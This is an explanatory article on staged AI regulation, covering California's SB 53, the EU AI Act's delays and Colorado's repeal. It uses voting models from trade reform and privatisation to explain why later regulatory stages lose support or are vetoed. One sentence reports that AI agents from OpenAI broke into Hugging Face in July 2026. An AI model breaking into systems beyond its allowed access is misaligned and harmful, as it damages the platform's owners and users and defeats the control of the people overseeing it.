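# Staged AI regulation and the political survival of its later stages

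## What staged AI regulation is and how a later stage can fail

Staged regulation introduces rules in steps, with wider or stricter duties planned for later. Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) often take this form. The first stage typically covers a few large companies and requires something fairly inexpensive of them, such as publishing a plan for handling dangerous capabilities. Lawmakers leave audits, or the inclusion of smaller companies, for later. A later stage may already have a date in the statute, or it may be only an announced intention. The European Union's AI Act sets dates for its stages. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, shows seven milestones between February 2025 and August 2028. The alternative to stages is a package, which economists call a "big bang", where the legislature adopts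 every measure at once.

A later stage of regulation can fail because it still needs political support when it falls due. By then, companies know what the first stage cost them, a different party may control the legislature, and opponents of further regulation have had years to organise.

### Why lawmakers regulate in stages

One reason to regulate in stages is that lawmakers expect to learn. In December 2024, the bipartisan AI task force of the US House of Representatives made an incremental approach one of its guiding ideas, according to Route Fifty's *House AI Task Force recommends sector-specific regs in final report* (2024). Axios' *House unveils bipartisan AI report* (2024) described this as policy that adapts to advances in AI.

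Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) give an economic version of the case in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Their regulator does not know how much harm a new system will do. Taxing developers for the harm they cause falls short of the best outcome, because developers hold different beliefs about that harm and the regulator cannot observe those beliefs. The policy that achieves the best outcome has two steps. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a limited trial, then uses the trial's results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. This policy covers a single product, but the same logic applies to a body of law, and in both cases it depends on the regulator still being able to refuse at the second decision.

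Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, doubts that this condition will hold. Policymakers learn most of what they need to know about a technology by watching people use it, but as its use grows, the industry also gains political power. By the time policymakers have worked out the right rule, the industry may be able to block it. Callander describes this as a race, and a staged law relies on policymakers winning it.

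Regulators also need time to build capacity. *The Last Vote* (2025), a proposal for phased governance of language models, lists agencies' lack of technical skill among the reasons comprehensive rules cannot come at once, and predicts that agencies will gain that skill by doing the work. Preparation has run late in Europe, where standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 for the technical standards that companies were to follow under the AI Act. By October 2026 they had published one of them.

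A small first step also meets less opposition. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have created a state board that could update which models the bill covered. Its successor, SB 53, mainly requires disclosure and became law in September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, describes it as much narrower than its predecessor.

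*The Last Vote* also predicts, more hopefully, that early successes will win allies for the later stages, and that firms that comply early will gain an advantage, turning industry in favour of the rules. There are good reasons to expect a first stage to have the opposite political effect.

### Thresholds, licences and high-risk systems

A compute threshold is a cut-off in the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, above which duties apply. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication, and the count is a total for the whole training run, not a speed. To reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would have to run without pause for almost four months. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that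 compares a measured quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Under SB 53, anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. A frontier developer whose annual revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million is a large frontier developer and has more duties. The advantage of a compute threshold is that it exempts almost everyone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimated that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. But computation is a poor measure of danger, so *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends it as a first filter for closer scrutiny, not as a basis for high-stakes decisions.

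A licensing rule requires developers to get official permission before training or releasing certain models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes something similar, in which only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky models. Under the main American proposals of 2026, a developer could go ahead without permission until an official steps in. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would license the independent organisations that assess developers, and would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A draft bill from the developer Anthropic would let the government block a model only with a judge's approval, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*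 reported.

The EU's AI Act draws a different kind of line, based on what a system is used for. Systems with certain uses are classed as high-risk and carry heavier duties. Some qualify because they are safety components of products that EU safety law already covers, others because the Act lists their use. TechRadar's *Regulated industries are already ahead of the AI Act* gives credit scoring and the screening of job applicants as examples. These duties extend well beyond AI developers to organizations such as banks and hospitals.

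### Widening steps and tightening steps

A widening step applies existing duties to more firms, models or uses. A tightening step puts stricter duties on those the law already covers. The distinction matters because the two kinds of step draw objections from different people.

Suppose a legislature lowers a compute threshold so that mid-sized developers must also publish safety plans. The largest developers pay nothing extra, and they may even benefit, since fixed compliance costs are a heavier burden for smaller rivals. Something like this happened after the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. Research collected in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) found that the burden was heavier on smaller firms and that the web-technology market became more concentrated as sites moved to large vendors that could afford to comply. Now suppose the legislature instead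 keeps the threshold where it is and requires outside audits. The largest developers have a strong reason to fight this, and most smaller firms have little reason to care. But a small firm that expects to outgrow the threshold will also dislike the audits, and a trade association with members above and below the threshold may oppose both changes.

An earlier version of SB 53, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), contained a later stage of each kind. It required yearly independent audits from January 1, 2030, and let the state's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the act covered, a power that could have been used to widen it. Legislators removed both provisions before passage, and the committee's analysis lists them among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The act replaced the attorney general's power with an annual report that recommends changes in scope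 to the legislature, so any widening now requires a new vote.

### How a later stage fails

Staged regulation is meant to allow learning, so dropping a later stage is reasonable if the first stage shows that its stricter duties would be pointless. The failures that matter are those of stages still worth having, and they happen in five main ways.

The legislature may never enact the later stage. If the first act contains only an intention to add it, opponents just need the legislature to do nothing. Bargaining can also remove a stage that was already drafted, as it did with California's audits.

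Lawmakers may postpone a later stage. In 2026 the EU moved its main duties for high-risk systems from August of that year to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The motives behind a delay are often hard to separate. The missing standards were a real obstacle and one of the official reasons for this delay. But Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Brussels merely bought itself time. A postponed stage remains law, but it has to survive several more years of lobbying.

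The legislature may also weaken or repeal the stage. Colorado did both in May 2026, when a single act repealed and replaced its 2024 AI statute weeks before the statute was to take effect. The 2024 statute was the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. The new law drops the annual impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains, and relies more on notices to the people affected.

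Finally, another level of government may override a later stage. Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. A federal "floor" lets stricter state rules stand, while a "ceiling" does not. The FRONTIER Act originally included a clause that would have barred states from adding new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's two lead sponsors now proposes a floor. A single bill can also add a stage at one level of government while closing off stages at another, as would a Senate draft that gives the federal government the power to block unsafe models and overrides state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Courts can also stop a stage, at least temporarily. In April 2026, on terms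 the parties had agreed, a federal court barred Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the state's AI law against violations that occur before the court has ruled on a request to suspend the law, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026).

These failures differ in how much opponents have to do. They have less to do when the next stage needs a new vote, because its supporters must then assemble a majority. If the stage is already in the statute, opponents must assemble a majority to block it, or get a court or a higher government to do so. A later stage's survival therefore depends heavily on the default outcome, meaning what the law will require if the legislature does nothing further.

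### The argument in four steps

Delays and repeals could be no more than bad luck, or the ordinary friction of politics. Political economy offers a reason to expect them, in four steps:

1. Uncertainty lets the first stage pass. Many of those who will end up paying do not know it yet, or think they have a fair chance of gaining.
2. People find out from the first stage who gains and who pays.
3. Interests reorganise around that knowledge. Those who pay form associations and hire lobbyists, and those who are content with things as they stand see no reason to go on.
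4. The next stage loses its majority, or it meets a blocking group: an organised interest or institution whose opposition is enough to stop it.

The core of this idea comes from *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991), which examines why governments so often fail to adopt policies that economists consider efficient. Voters in its model are rational and risk-neutral. They know how many people will gain from a reform but not whether they will be among them, a condition known as identity uncertainty. They can therefore reject a reform that would have helped most of them, or accept one that hurts most of them. Once a reform is in force, people see how they fare under it and may repeal it at a second vote. If they reject it, they never learn how they would have fared, so the rejection stands. Because voters learn enough to correct only the second mistake, the model produces a bias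 towards the status quo.

In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, the second vote is about keeping the same reform, while the second vote on a staged law is about adding to it. The first stage can turn people against the next one only if they learn something about the next one from it. A developer that has published safety plans for two years knows a good deal about dealing with the regulator but less about what an audit would cost. A firm below the threshold has only watched other firms comply.

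Knowledge does not always lead to opposition, either. Fernandez and Rodrik's historical cases are Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s, where authoritarian governments opened up trade against the wishes of business. Business then became the new policy's strongest defender. A later comment on their paper, also titled *Resistance to Reform* (2004), gives a general reason. A reform encourages people to move into the activities that benefit from it, and those who have moved vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it had they known the outcome in advance. Interests can therefore reorganise in favour of a next stage, but only if some people gain from the first stage and know that they do.

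### From trade reform and privatisation to AI

Economists developed these ideas for trade reform and the privatisation of state-owned economies, where gains of that kind are easy to find. An exporter can see new orders after a tariff cut, and an investor can acquire a factory when the state sells it. Economists who favoured gradual reform in Eastern Europe in the early 1990s counted on such gains, and wanted to sequence the reforms so that each stage would create a constituency for the next.

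The benefit of an AI safety rule is mostly the harm it prevents, and it is spread over the whole public. SB 53 is concerned with incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. If the law prevents one, nobody will be able to identify the people it protected. The cost falls on companies that are easy to identify. During the first stage of such a law, these companies therefore learn what it costs them, while the public learns almost nothing about what it gains. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* finds the same imbalance in the research on the GDPR. One study put the cost to technology firms at about 2.1 per cent of profits. None of the studies measured the privacy benefit, which does not show up in company accounts and so has no lobbyists. Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* points out that rules for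 technologies that do not yet exist make this worse, because their costs come early and their benefits come late.

Vote counts are also less informative for AI regulation than for trade policy. Fernandez and Rodrik assume that a reform is more likely to pass the more people favour it. A handful of AI developers have very few votes, but Callander argues that an interest group's influence also depends on its money, public sympathy for it and where the votes it can deliver are located. He cites as a warning the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections. A group that can block AI rules is probably a more serious danger to them than the loss of majority support, especially for steps that tighten the rules.

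The uncertainty is also different. A company that trains models with more than 10^26 operations knows from the start that the law is aimed at it. It may be unsure what the duties will cost, but it has little identity uncertainty for the first stage to remove. If it accepts that stage, the likelier reason is that complying costs little. Identity uncertainty is real for steps that extend the law to more firms. A small developer cannot be sure that it will ever cross the threshold, and a business that buys AI tools may not know whether its use of them will count as high-risk. The argument from trade reform fits these firms better than it fits the largest developers.

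Some people do gain visibly from AI rules. Auditors get work, and a developer that already meets the standard may be glad to see its rivals held to it. Anthropic supported SB 53, while several technology trade associations opposed it or demanded changes. The public also sometimes pays attention. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in November more than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Because that result combines AI with data centers, it does not show how many of these voters were thinking of catastrophic risks or would support stricter duties on developers.

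## Working out whether the second vote will pass

Whether a majority will want to continue after the first stage depends on how many interests stand to gain, how many stand to lose, and how many already know which group they are in. With estimates of these numbers, we can calculate how the second vote will go. Fernandez and Rodrik illustrate the simplest case with two small examples that use shares of a population. The examples are easier to follow with 100 interests, such as companies or trade groups, that have one vote each.

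### Unanimous support, then defeat

Ten of the 100 interests know from the start that the measure will bring them a gain of 0.3 each, in whatever unit they count. The other 90 are unsure. They know that 20 of them will gain 0.3 and that 70 will lose 0.067, but not which of them. Each therefore expects, on average,

(20 × 0.3 − 70 × 0.067) ÷ 90 ≈ +0.015.

The voters are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average result, so this small gain is enough for them and the first vote passes 100 to 0. Once the measure is in force, every interest sees how it has fared, and a vote on whether to continue fails 30 to 70. The measure is still worth having overall, since the winners gain 9 in total and the losers lose about 4.7.

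Nobody miscalculated at the first vote. Most of the yes votes came from interests with a reasonable bet, and 70 of them lost it.

Interests that foresee the repeal may reject the measure at the first vote. Suppose the gains and losses recur each year, the second vote comes after one year, and every interest has to spend 0.02 at the outset to adapt. An unsure interest could expect to gain about 0.03 over two years, which covers the cost, but only 0.015 over one year, which is too little. All 100 can work out that the measure will lose the second vote, so the 90 vote against it at the first. The cost figures are invented, but Fernandez and Rodrik prove that voters will sometimes reject a temporary reform that they would have accepted as a permanent one.

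### A popular measure that never starts

In the other example, 60 interests would gain 0.2 each and 40 would lose 0.2 each. Forty of the winners already know that they will win. That leaves 60 unsure interests, of which 20 will win and 40 will lose, and each of them expects

(20 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.2) ÷ 60 ≈ −0.067.

The vote fails 40 to 60. Had every interest known its own future, the measure would have passed 60 to 40.

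If each measure were put to a single vote, uncertainty would not favour either side, since it passes one of these measures and stops the other. The bias towards the status quo appears when voters can vote again. The 70 losers in the earlier example can use what they have learned to repeal their measure, but the 60 unsure interests here have learned nothing, so they still expect −0.067 and will vote the same way every time.

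When a legislature drops a later stage, estimates of its cost also go untested. California's legislators removed the yearly audits from SB 53, so developers' experience under that law won't show whether the cost estimates that contributed to the opposition in 2025 were right.

### People who adapt to a measure and then defend it

Ciccone pointed out in his 2004 comment on the paper that the bias arises only if support for keeping a measure, after people have tried it, is no greater than it would have been had everyone known the outcome in advance. The 100-interest example meets this condition by construction, because the same 30 interests gain either way. The condition can fail in Fernandez and Rodrik's own model of trade reform.

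The model has two sectors, and the reform raises wages in one of them. A worker in the other sector knows that switching would cost her a good deal. Before the reform, she compares her present job at current prices with the new job at the prices the reform would bring, less the cost of moving, and votes no. If the reform passes anyway, she compares both jobs at the new prices and may decide to switch. If she does, then by the second vote she has already paid for the move and works in the favoured sector, so she votes to keep the reform. Ciccone proves that enough switches of this kind can make the reform permanent.

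In the 100-interest example, the second vote would pass 51 to 49 if 21 of the 70 losers rearranged their business so that repeal would hurt them.

Ciccone also builds a version of the model in which moving is free and workers learn how productive they are in the other sector only by working there. In that version, nobody has sunk any money by the time of the second vote, and the bias against reform returns. The outcome of the second vote therefore depends a good deal on whether the first stage leads people to make investments they cannot recover.

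AI laws do lead to such investments, but these investments probably affect a later stage less than they do in the trade model. A developer that has hired a safety team and built a reporting system will not get the money back if the legislature repeals the law, so it has less reason to fight for repeal. But it has not yet paid for the next stage, and its past spending gives it no reason to welcome new costs.

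The bias is not always harmful. In a 2001 working paper, Ciccone considers voters who are all equally unsure whether they will gain or lose. They approve exactly those measures whose total gains exceed their total losses. Suppose 60 interests would gain 0.1 each and 40 would lose 0.2 each, a net loss of 2. If everyone knows which group they are in, the measure passes 60 to 40. If nobody knows, each expects to lose 0.02 and they reject it unanimously. In this case, uncertainty protects the minority, which would lose more than the majority would gain.

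### When the measure reaches people in turn

In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, all voters learn at the same time how a reform affects them. But a staged law affects some people before others, and those still waiting draw conclusions from what happens to the first group. Van Wijnbergen and Willems model this situation in *Learning Dynamics and Support for Economic Reforms* (2016). Their main case is privatisation, where a government sells state firms one after another while people in the unsold firms watch.

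Let *g* be the share of all interests that will end up as winners. Let *a* be the share that already know they will win, and *b* the share that already know they will lose. Everyone knows these three numbers, and every win is as large as every loss. The winners not yet identified make up *g* − *a* of the total, and the losers not yet identified make up 1 − *g* − *b*. An interest that is still unsure expects to gain only if more winners than losers remain:

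g − a > 1 − g − b

Moving the terms around gives the condition for the unsure to support going on:

a < 2g + b − 1

The right-hand side is the critical share. Once the known winners reach it, voters who are still unsure turn against continuing. If the known winners are still less than half of the voters at that point, the measure loses its majority.

| Share who will win (g) | Known losers (b) | Critical share | What happens as winners become known |
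|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Majority lost when 30 of 100 know they have won |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | Majority lost when 20 of 100 know they have won |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | Safe: more than half know they have won before the unsure turn |

In the first row, 60 of the 100 interests will win and 40 will lose. Ten of the 40 already know that they will lose.

| Known winners | Still unsure | Winners among the unsure | Chance of winning for each | Votes to continue |
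|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 60 | 67% | 90 |
| 10 | 80 | 50 | 63% | 90 |
| 20 | 70 | 40 | 57% | 90 |
| 29 | 61 | 31 | 51% | 90 |
| 30 | 60 | 30 | 50% | 30 |

The measure fails because it has produced only winners so far. The number of winning places is fixed, so each new winner lowers the odds for everyone still waiting. Statisticians call this sampling without replacement, as when each ace a player draws from a pack leaves fewer for the others.

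In the table, support stays at 90 until it collapses, so asking interests only whether they were for or against would give no warning. Asking how likely they thought they were to gain would give some, because that chance slides from 67 per cent towards 50 before support collapses.

Van Wijnbergen and Willems also calculate how good a measure has to look to survive. If the public believes that the winners come first, a government can complete the measure by revealing only winners when *g* is at least 3/4 − *b*/2. If there are no known losers, people must expect three-quarters of all interests to win for this to work. A measure that benefits 60 or 70 per cent of interests therefore fails partway through, even though it can start with a large majority and would keep one once complete.

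The paper cites as evidence governments that lost support while their reforms were succeeding. In 2006, Slovakia's economy was growing by 6.3 per cent, and unemployment had fallen from about 20 per cent to 10.6 per cent in four years. Voters still removed the government, and its successor reversed many of the reforms. But governments lose elections for many reasons, and the paper does not measure what unsure voters believed about their own prospects. Egypt's case is closer to direct evidence of the mechanism. When Egypt suspended its privatisation programme in 2009, officials explained that most of the attractive firms had been sold and that those left were overstaffed and technologically outdated.

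### Unequal stakes

Winners and losers rarely have the same amount at stake. Let each winner gain *G* and each loser lose *L*. The unsure now support going on as long as (g − a) × G exceeds (1 − g − b) × L, which gives

critical share = g − (1 − g − b) × L/G

Van Wijnbergen and Willems do not give this formula, but it follows from their set-up by the same steps as before. They note that unequal stakes would change which reforms can pass but not the mechanism. When *G* and *L* are equal, the formula reduces to 2g + b − 1.

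In Fernandez and Rodrik's example of 100 interests, *g* is 0.3, *b* is zero, *G* is 0.3 and *L* is 0.067, so the critical share is 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.067/0.3, or about 0.144. Ten interests know at the start that they will win, which puts the share of known winners at 0.1, only a little below the critical share. If four more learn that they will win, the 86 unsure interests still expect a tiny gain and the vote is 100 to 0. If a fifth does, the remaining 85 expect a tiny loss and the vote is 15 to 85. The measure can therefore fail long before the 70 losers find out that they will lose.

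Larger losses lower the critical share. If each loser stood to lose 0.134 instead of 0.067, the critical share would fall below zero, and unsure voters would vote no from the start.

### Why naming losers can help

The term *b* enters the formula with a plus sign. Each identified loser is certain to vote against the measure, but also leaves one fewer losing place among the people who are still unsure, which improves their odds. In the first two rows of the earlier table, identifying ten losers raises the critical share from 0.2 to 0.3.

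This could even rescue Fernandez and Rodrik's popular measure that never starts. In that example, *g* is 0.6 and 40 winners already know they will win, so *a* is 0.4, well above the critical share of 0.2. Suppose the government can credibly name 21 of the 40 losers before the vote. The 39 interests still unsure now include 20 winners and 19 losers, so each expects to gain slightly. The measure passes 79 to 21 instead of failing 40 to 60. Van Wijnbergen and Willems cite earlier work by the economist Kai Konrad on a related tactic he called "inverse campaigning", in which a party that wants a reform has an incentive to point out who will lose from it.

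This tactic is risky because it works only while the known losers remain a minority, and the people named as losers have a strong reason to organise. It also depends on what the public believes about the order in which outcomes appear.

### When nobody knows how many will win

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone knows how many interests will win. Under aggregate uncertainty, people do not know this total either. Early results then give them information about the measure as a whole, which is why the usual advice is to begin where success is likely. *The Last Vote* uses similar reasoning in relying on "visible early successes" to have a demonstration effect.

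The advice works if voters are naive. Suppose a government begins with the winners and voters mistake them for a random sample. As the successes accumulate, voters conclude that nearly everyone will win. Their estimate of *g* rises towards 1, the critical share rises with it, and the known winners become a majority before anyone withdraws support.

Voters who realise that the government is starting with the winners learn nothing from the early successes, since they would have seen the same successes whether 55 or 95 per cent were going to win. Their estimate of *g* does not change, and the critical share applies as before. When the first loser appears, these voters conclude that no winners are left, because they expected all the winners to come first. The measure then loses its majority at once unless the known winners already make up half of the voters.

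If the order is random and everyone knows it, early results are unbiased evidence. Van Wijnbergen and Willems argue that good news can still reduce support. They assume that people estimate *g* as the proportion of winners among the outcomes seen so far, and calculate how far the known winners fall short of the critical share. Once *a* exceeds √(2b) − b, each new winner narrows that gap.

But a smaller gap does not make the unsure less hopeful here. Suppose that, of 100 interests, 30 are known winners and 5 are known losers. People estimate that each of the 65 unsure interests has the same 86 per cent chance of winning as the whole group. After five more winners, the gap has narrowed from about 46 points to 45, yet each unsure interest's chance has risen to 87.5 per cent. The gap shrinks partly because fewer interests remain to be reached. Under a random order, good news turns people away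 only if they are already fairly confident of the total number of winners. Another success then barely changes their estimate of that total, but leaves one fewer winning place for those still unsure.

*Learning While Voting* (Strulovici, 2009) analyses a group that repeatedly votes on whether to continue with a risky policy. The number of winners is not limited, and one member's success has no bearing on whether another will succeed. In this model, when one member turns out to be a winner, those who are still unsure become more willing to continue, because the policy has gained a firm supporter and is more likely to last long enough for them to benefit too. Groups still give up too early, because members fear that a majority of winners will lock them into a policy that hurts them (the "loser trap") and that, if they turn out to be winners themselves, the others will abandon the policy ("winner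 frustration"). Strulovici's remedy is a voting rule, fixed at the outset, under which continuing requires more votes as time passes, since a good policy should have produced more winners by then.

### Suspicion and optimism among voters

The voters in these models all see the same news. In *The Political Economy of Zero-Sum Thinking*, Ali, Mihm and Siga (2025) ask what happens when some voters may have private information. In their example, three voters decide on a policy that will give two of them a gain of 2 and the third a loss of 3. Each voter's expected gain is 1/3, so all three would vote yes if they knew that none of them had private information.

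Suppose each voter now has a small chance of having privately learned whether she will win or lose. Ann has learned nothing. Her vote matters only if the other two split. If uninformed voters are voting no, the yes in that split must have come from someone who knows she will win, while the no probably came from another uninformed voter. One of the two winning places is then taken, so Ann's chance of winning falls from two-thirds to about one-half, and she expects to lose half a point. She therefore votes no. Every other uninformed voter does the same, so the assumption that they vote no turns out to be correct. The policy almost certainly fails, although nearly everyone would have preferred it on the evidence they had.

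This outcome is possible but not inevitable, because there is another equilibrium in which all the uninformed vote yes. Ali and colleagues find that this outcome cannot arise if voters learn only how many people will gain in total, but that it can if they learn who is first in line. A regulator reporting on a first stage would therefore run less of this risk with figures for the whole industry than with stories about particular companies that did well. A rival might also have read Anthropic's support for SB 53 as a sign that the law suited Anthropic. That is conjecture, but Ann makes the same kind of inference.

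Real people may not reason this strategically. In *Collective Experimentation*, Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2019) had 96 students play a voting game in groups of three. Each group chose between a safe project, which paid everyone 350 tokens, and a risky one, which paid each member either 500 or 50. Each member began with an even chance of being a "winner", who would earn 500 from the risky project, and some winners learned their type before the group voted on whether to continue. Theory predicts that a group voting by majority will always stop when it has exactly one known winner, because the other two members fear that if one of them also turns out to be a winner, the two winners will outvote the third. In the experiment, such groups stopped only 33 per cent of the time. Groups were no more likely to stop with one known winner than with none, and members who had not learned that they were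 winners cast 55 per cent of their votes for continuing. This tendency did not fade over 15 rounds.

The experiment tests the fear of being outvoted, not the loss of winning places, so it bears on van Wijnbergen and Willems only indirectly. It still suggests that the critical share calculation underestimates how long ordinary voters stay hopeful. Companies with analysts and lobbyists may behave more as the theory predicts.

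### Trying the measure in one region first

China also reformed its economy gradually, and early success there increased support for further reform. Van Wijnbergen and Willems attribute this to China's decision to reform one region after another, beginning with the inland province of Sichuan in 1978 and coastal Guangdong in 1980. Latin American and Eastern European governments generally reformed one firm or sector after another. A factory manager elsewhere in China could learn from a similar factory in Guangdong what the reform would do to hers. Gains in Guangdong did not reduce the number of people who could gain in the rest of the country, so people outside the province learned about their own prospects without their odds getting worse.

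This works only if the region is small, so that the people who lose from reform there cannot overturn a national majority. The region must also resemble the rest of the country. Chinese provinces did, because Mao had wanted each to be self-sufficient. Soviet regions specialised in particular industries, so reforming one would have been much like reforming a single sector. Finally, people who expect to gain from the reform must not be able to move in. China's household registration system restricted such movement. The explanation is plausible, but van Wijnbergen and Willems present it informally and leave a model with both regions and sectors for later work.

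Regional trials can also help when reforming a single industry, if the region has a representative sample of that industry's firms. The paper mentions special zones for electronics in Malaysia and for clothing in Mauritius.

American states are poor test regions for AI rules aimed at the largest developers. SB 53 covers much the same companies that a federal law would, so California is testing the rule on nearly all the affected companies instead of a small sample. A state law on how hospitals or banks use AI comes closer to the Chinese case, since a hospital in Ohio can learn from one in Colorado how a similar law might affect it. *The Last Vote* proposes that municipal bodies test rules for political chatbots and content-moderation models during the first two years, which would keep the trial small. But the proposal calls for low-risk, highly visible settings, and results from those would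 be little help in predicting how the rules would affect high-risk systems.

### What carries over to an AI law

None of the research on critical shares is about AI, and there appears to be no published formal model in which interests vote on a later stage of AI regulation. The nearest models deal with other questions. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models how a general-purpose developer and the specialist firms that adapt its technology respond to minimum safety levels imposed from outside by a regulator. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, works out when to withhold a system, release it in stages or release it at once, and how much liability to attach. Those are stages of access to a product. Callander addresses the political problem in words, without a voting model. Applying the critical share to an AI law is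 therefore an inference from work on trade and privatisation, and each assumption needs checking.

Few AI rules go to a public ballot. Fernandez and Rodrik say that their argument also holds if decisions follow the preferences of a "median interest group", so the 100 voters can stand for the organised interests that take part in the fight over a bill. The argument does not hold if groups can turn strong feelings into influence at no cost. If lobbying did that perfectly, the 100-interest measure would survive its second vote, because the winners have more at stake than the losers. With AI safety rules, the opponents probably feel more strongly, since a few developers face large costs while each member of the public gains a little. Callander follows the political economist Mancur Olson in advising analysts to look at the weight of the interest groups on each side rather than at opinion polls.

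When influence is unequal, whether the known winners can carry the vote on their own depends on their share of the influence rather than their number. In the "safe" row of the earlier table, the 60 known winners out of 100 could not carry the vote on their own if they held only a third of the influence. The critical share still depends on a head count, because it concerns each unsure interest's chance of winning.

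*Majority rule.* Many legislatures require more than a simple majority. In the United States Senate, most bills need 60 votes out of 100 to overcome a filibuster. If a new stage needs 60 per cent, the known winners must reach that share before the unsure turn against it. With no known losers, this requires *g* to be at least 0.8 instead of 0.75. An organised group with a veto can stop the stage however many votes it has.

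*No compensation.* The models leave out payments to the losers, partly because a later majority could break the promise to make them.

The assumption that the total number of winners is known is the most doubtful one for AI, because nobody has a firm estimate of how many firms would gain from a wider AI law. If the regulator's reporting template turns out to be cheap for one mid-sized developer, it will probably be cheap for the next one too, so early good news should raise support. The critical share is a better guide where firms compete for a limited benefit, such as contracts from customers who prefer compliant suppliers.

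*Uncertainty about oneself.* The formula requires a group of interests that the law does not yet cover and that do not know how they will fare. A widening step has such a group.

An invented example shows how the formula could guide the choice of a first stage. A legislature plans to extend reporting duties to 100 mid-sized developers in waves, and each developer has one vote. All of them expect that 55 will win new contracts worth 2 each and that 45 will bear a net cost of 1 each. The critical share is 0.55 − 0.45 × 1/2, or 0.325. If the first wave consists of 35 volunteers who joined because they knew they would gain, the other 65 include only 20 winners and 45 losers. Those 65 expect to lose, so the next wave fails 35 to 65. If the legislature instead picks the 35 at random, the first wave might look less successful, with 19 winners and 16 losers. But the other 65 would then include 36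 winners and 29 losers, so they would expect to gain, and the next wave would pass 84 to 16.

A tightening step offers no such choice. The affected developers already know that it will apply to them and roughly whether it will hurt them, and one developer's good experience does not reduce another's chance of having one. With almost nobody left in the unsure group, *a* and *b* add up to nearly 1 and the critical share no longer matters. The forecast is then a count of those who expect to be better off under the stricter duty and those who expect to be worse off, plus a judgement of how much influence each side has.

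## Identifying who can block the next stage

A stricter duty can fail despite support from a large majority if one group can stop the vote. That group might be a party in a governing coalition, a minority of senators big enough to sustain a filibuster, or an industry whose allies control the committee that schedules the bill. Forecasting whether the duty will pass therefore means asking what each group that could block it will stand to lose by the time it comes up.

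### How two vetoes unravel a gradual plan

In *Sequencing of Economic Reforms in the Presence of Political Constraints*, Martinelli and Tommasi (1997) model a country in political deadlock, where some of the proposed measures hurt strongly organised interests. The government cannot commit to future measures, and interest groups can veto them. Under these conditions, only far-reaching reform has a chance of succeeding, even if it is quite costly. They built the model to explain why several Latin American countries chose radical reform.

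In a hypothetical example, a legislature is considering two measures. One replaces state AI laws with a single national rulebook, which saves developers money but leaves businesses that use AI with less protection. The other requires outside audits of developers and gives business users the results. Developers and business users can each veto either measure.

| | Developers | Business users |
|---|---|---|
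| National rulebook | +3 | −1 |
| Audits | −2 | +4 |
| Both | +1 | +3 |

Both groups would accept the two measures together. But if the legislature plans to pass the rulebook first and add audits later, developers will veto the audits once the rulebook is in force, because audits would cut their gain from 3 to 1. Business users anticipate that veto, which would leave them at −1, so they veto the rulebook.

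Reversing the order so that audits come first doesn't help. With audits in force, business users have a payoff of 4, which would drop to 3 if the rulebook followed, so they would veto the rulebook. Developers expect that veto to leave them at −2, so they refuse the audits. Neither measure passes, though both groups prefer having both to having neither.

A package solves the problem even if haste reduces its benefits. If doing everything at once lowers each group's gain by 0.8, developers still gain 0.2 and users 2.2. Both would gain more from a smooth two-step programme, but they can't have one, because whichever group gains first will not accept the second step. Martinelli and Tommasi (1995), in *Economic reforms and political constraints*, an earlier version of the paper, call this the "time inconsistency of gradual sequencing". A plan is time-inconsistent if it looks best at the start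 but the people who made it, or who must consent to it, will not want to carry it out later.

The Senate draft that would pair a federal power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws resembles such a package. If Congress passed the two parts separately, one side would have to wait for the part it wants.

The result depends on business users' foresight. If they had trusted the promise of audits, the rulebook would have passed and the process would have stopped there. Users would have been worse off than before and unable to repeal the rulebook, because developers would have vetoed the repeal.

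### When staying put is not an option

In this example, developers could refuse the audits because they could keep the rulebook without them. If the rulebook lapsed unless audits followed, developers would get 1 by accepting the audits and 0 by refusing, so they would accept. Knowing that, users would accept the rulebook.

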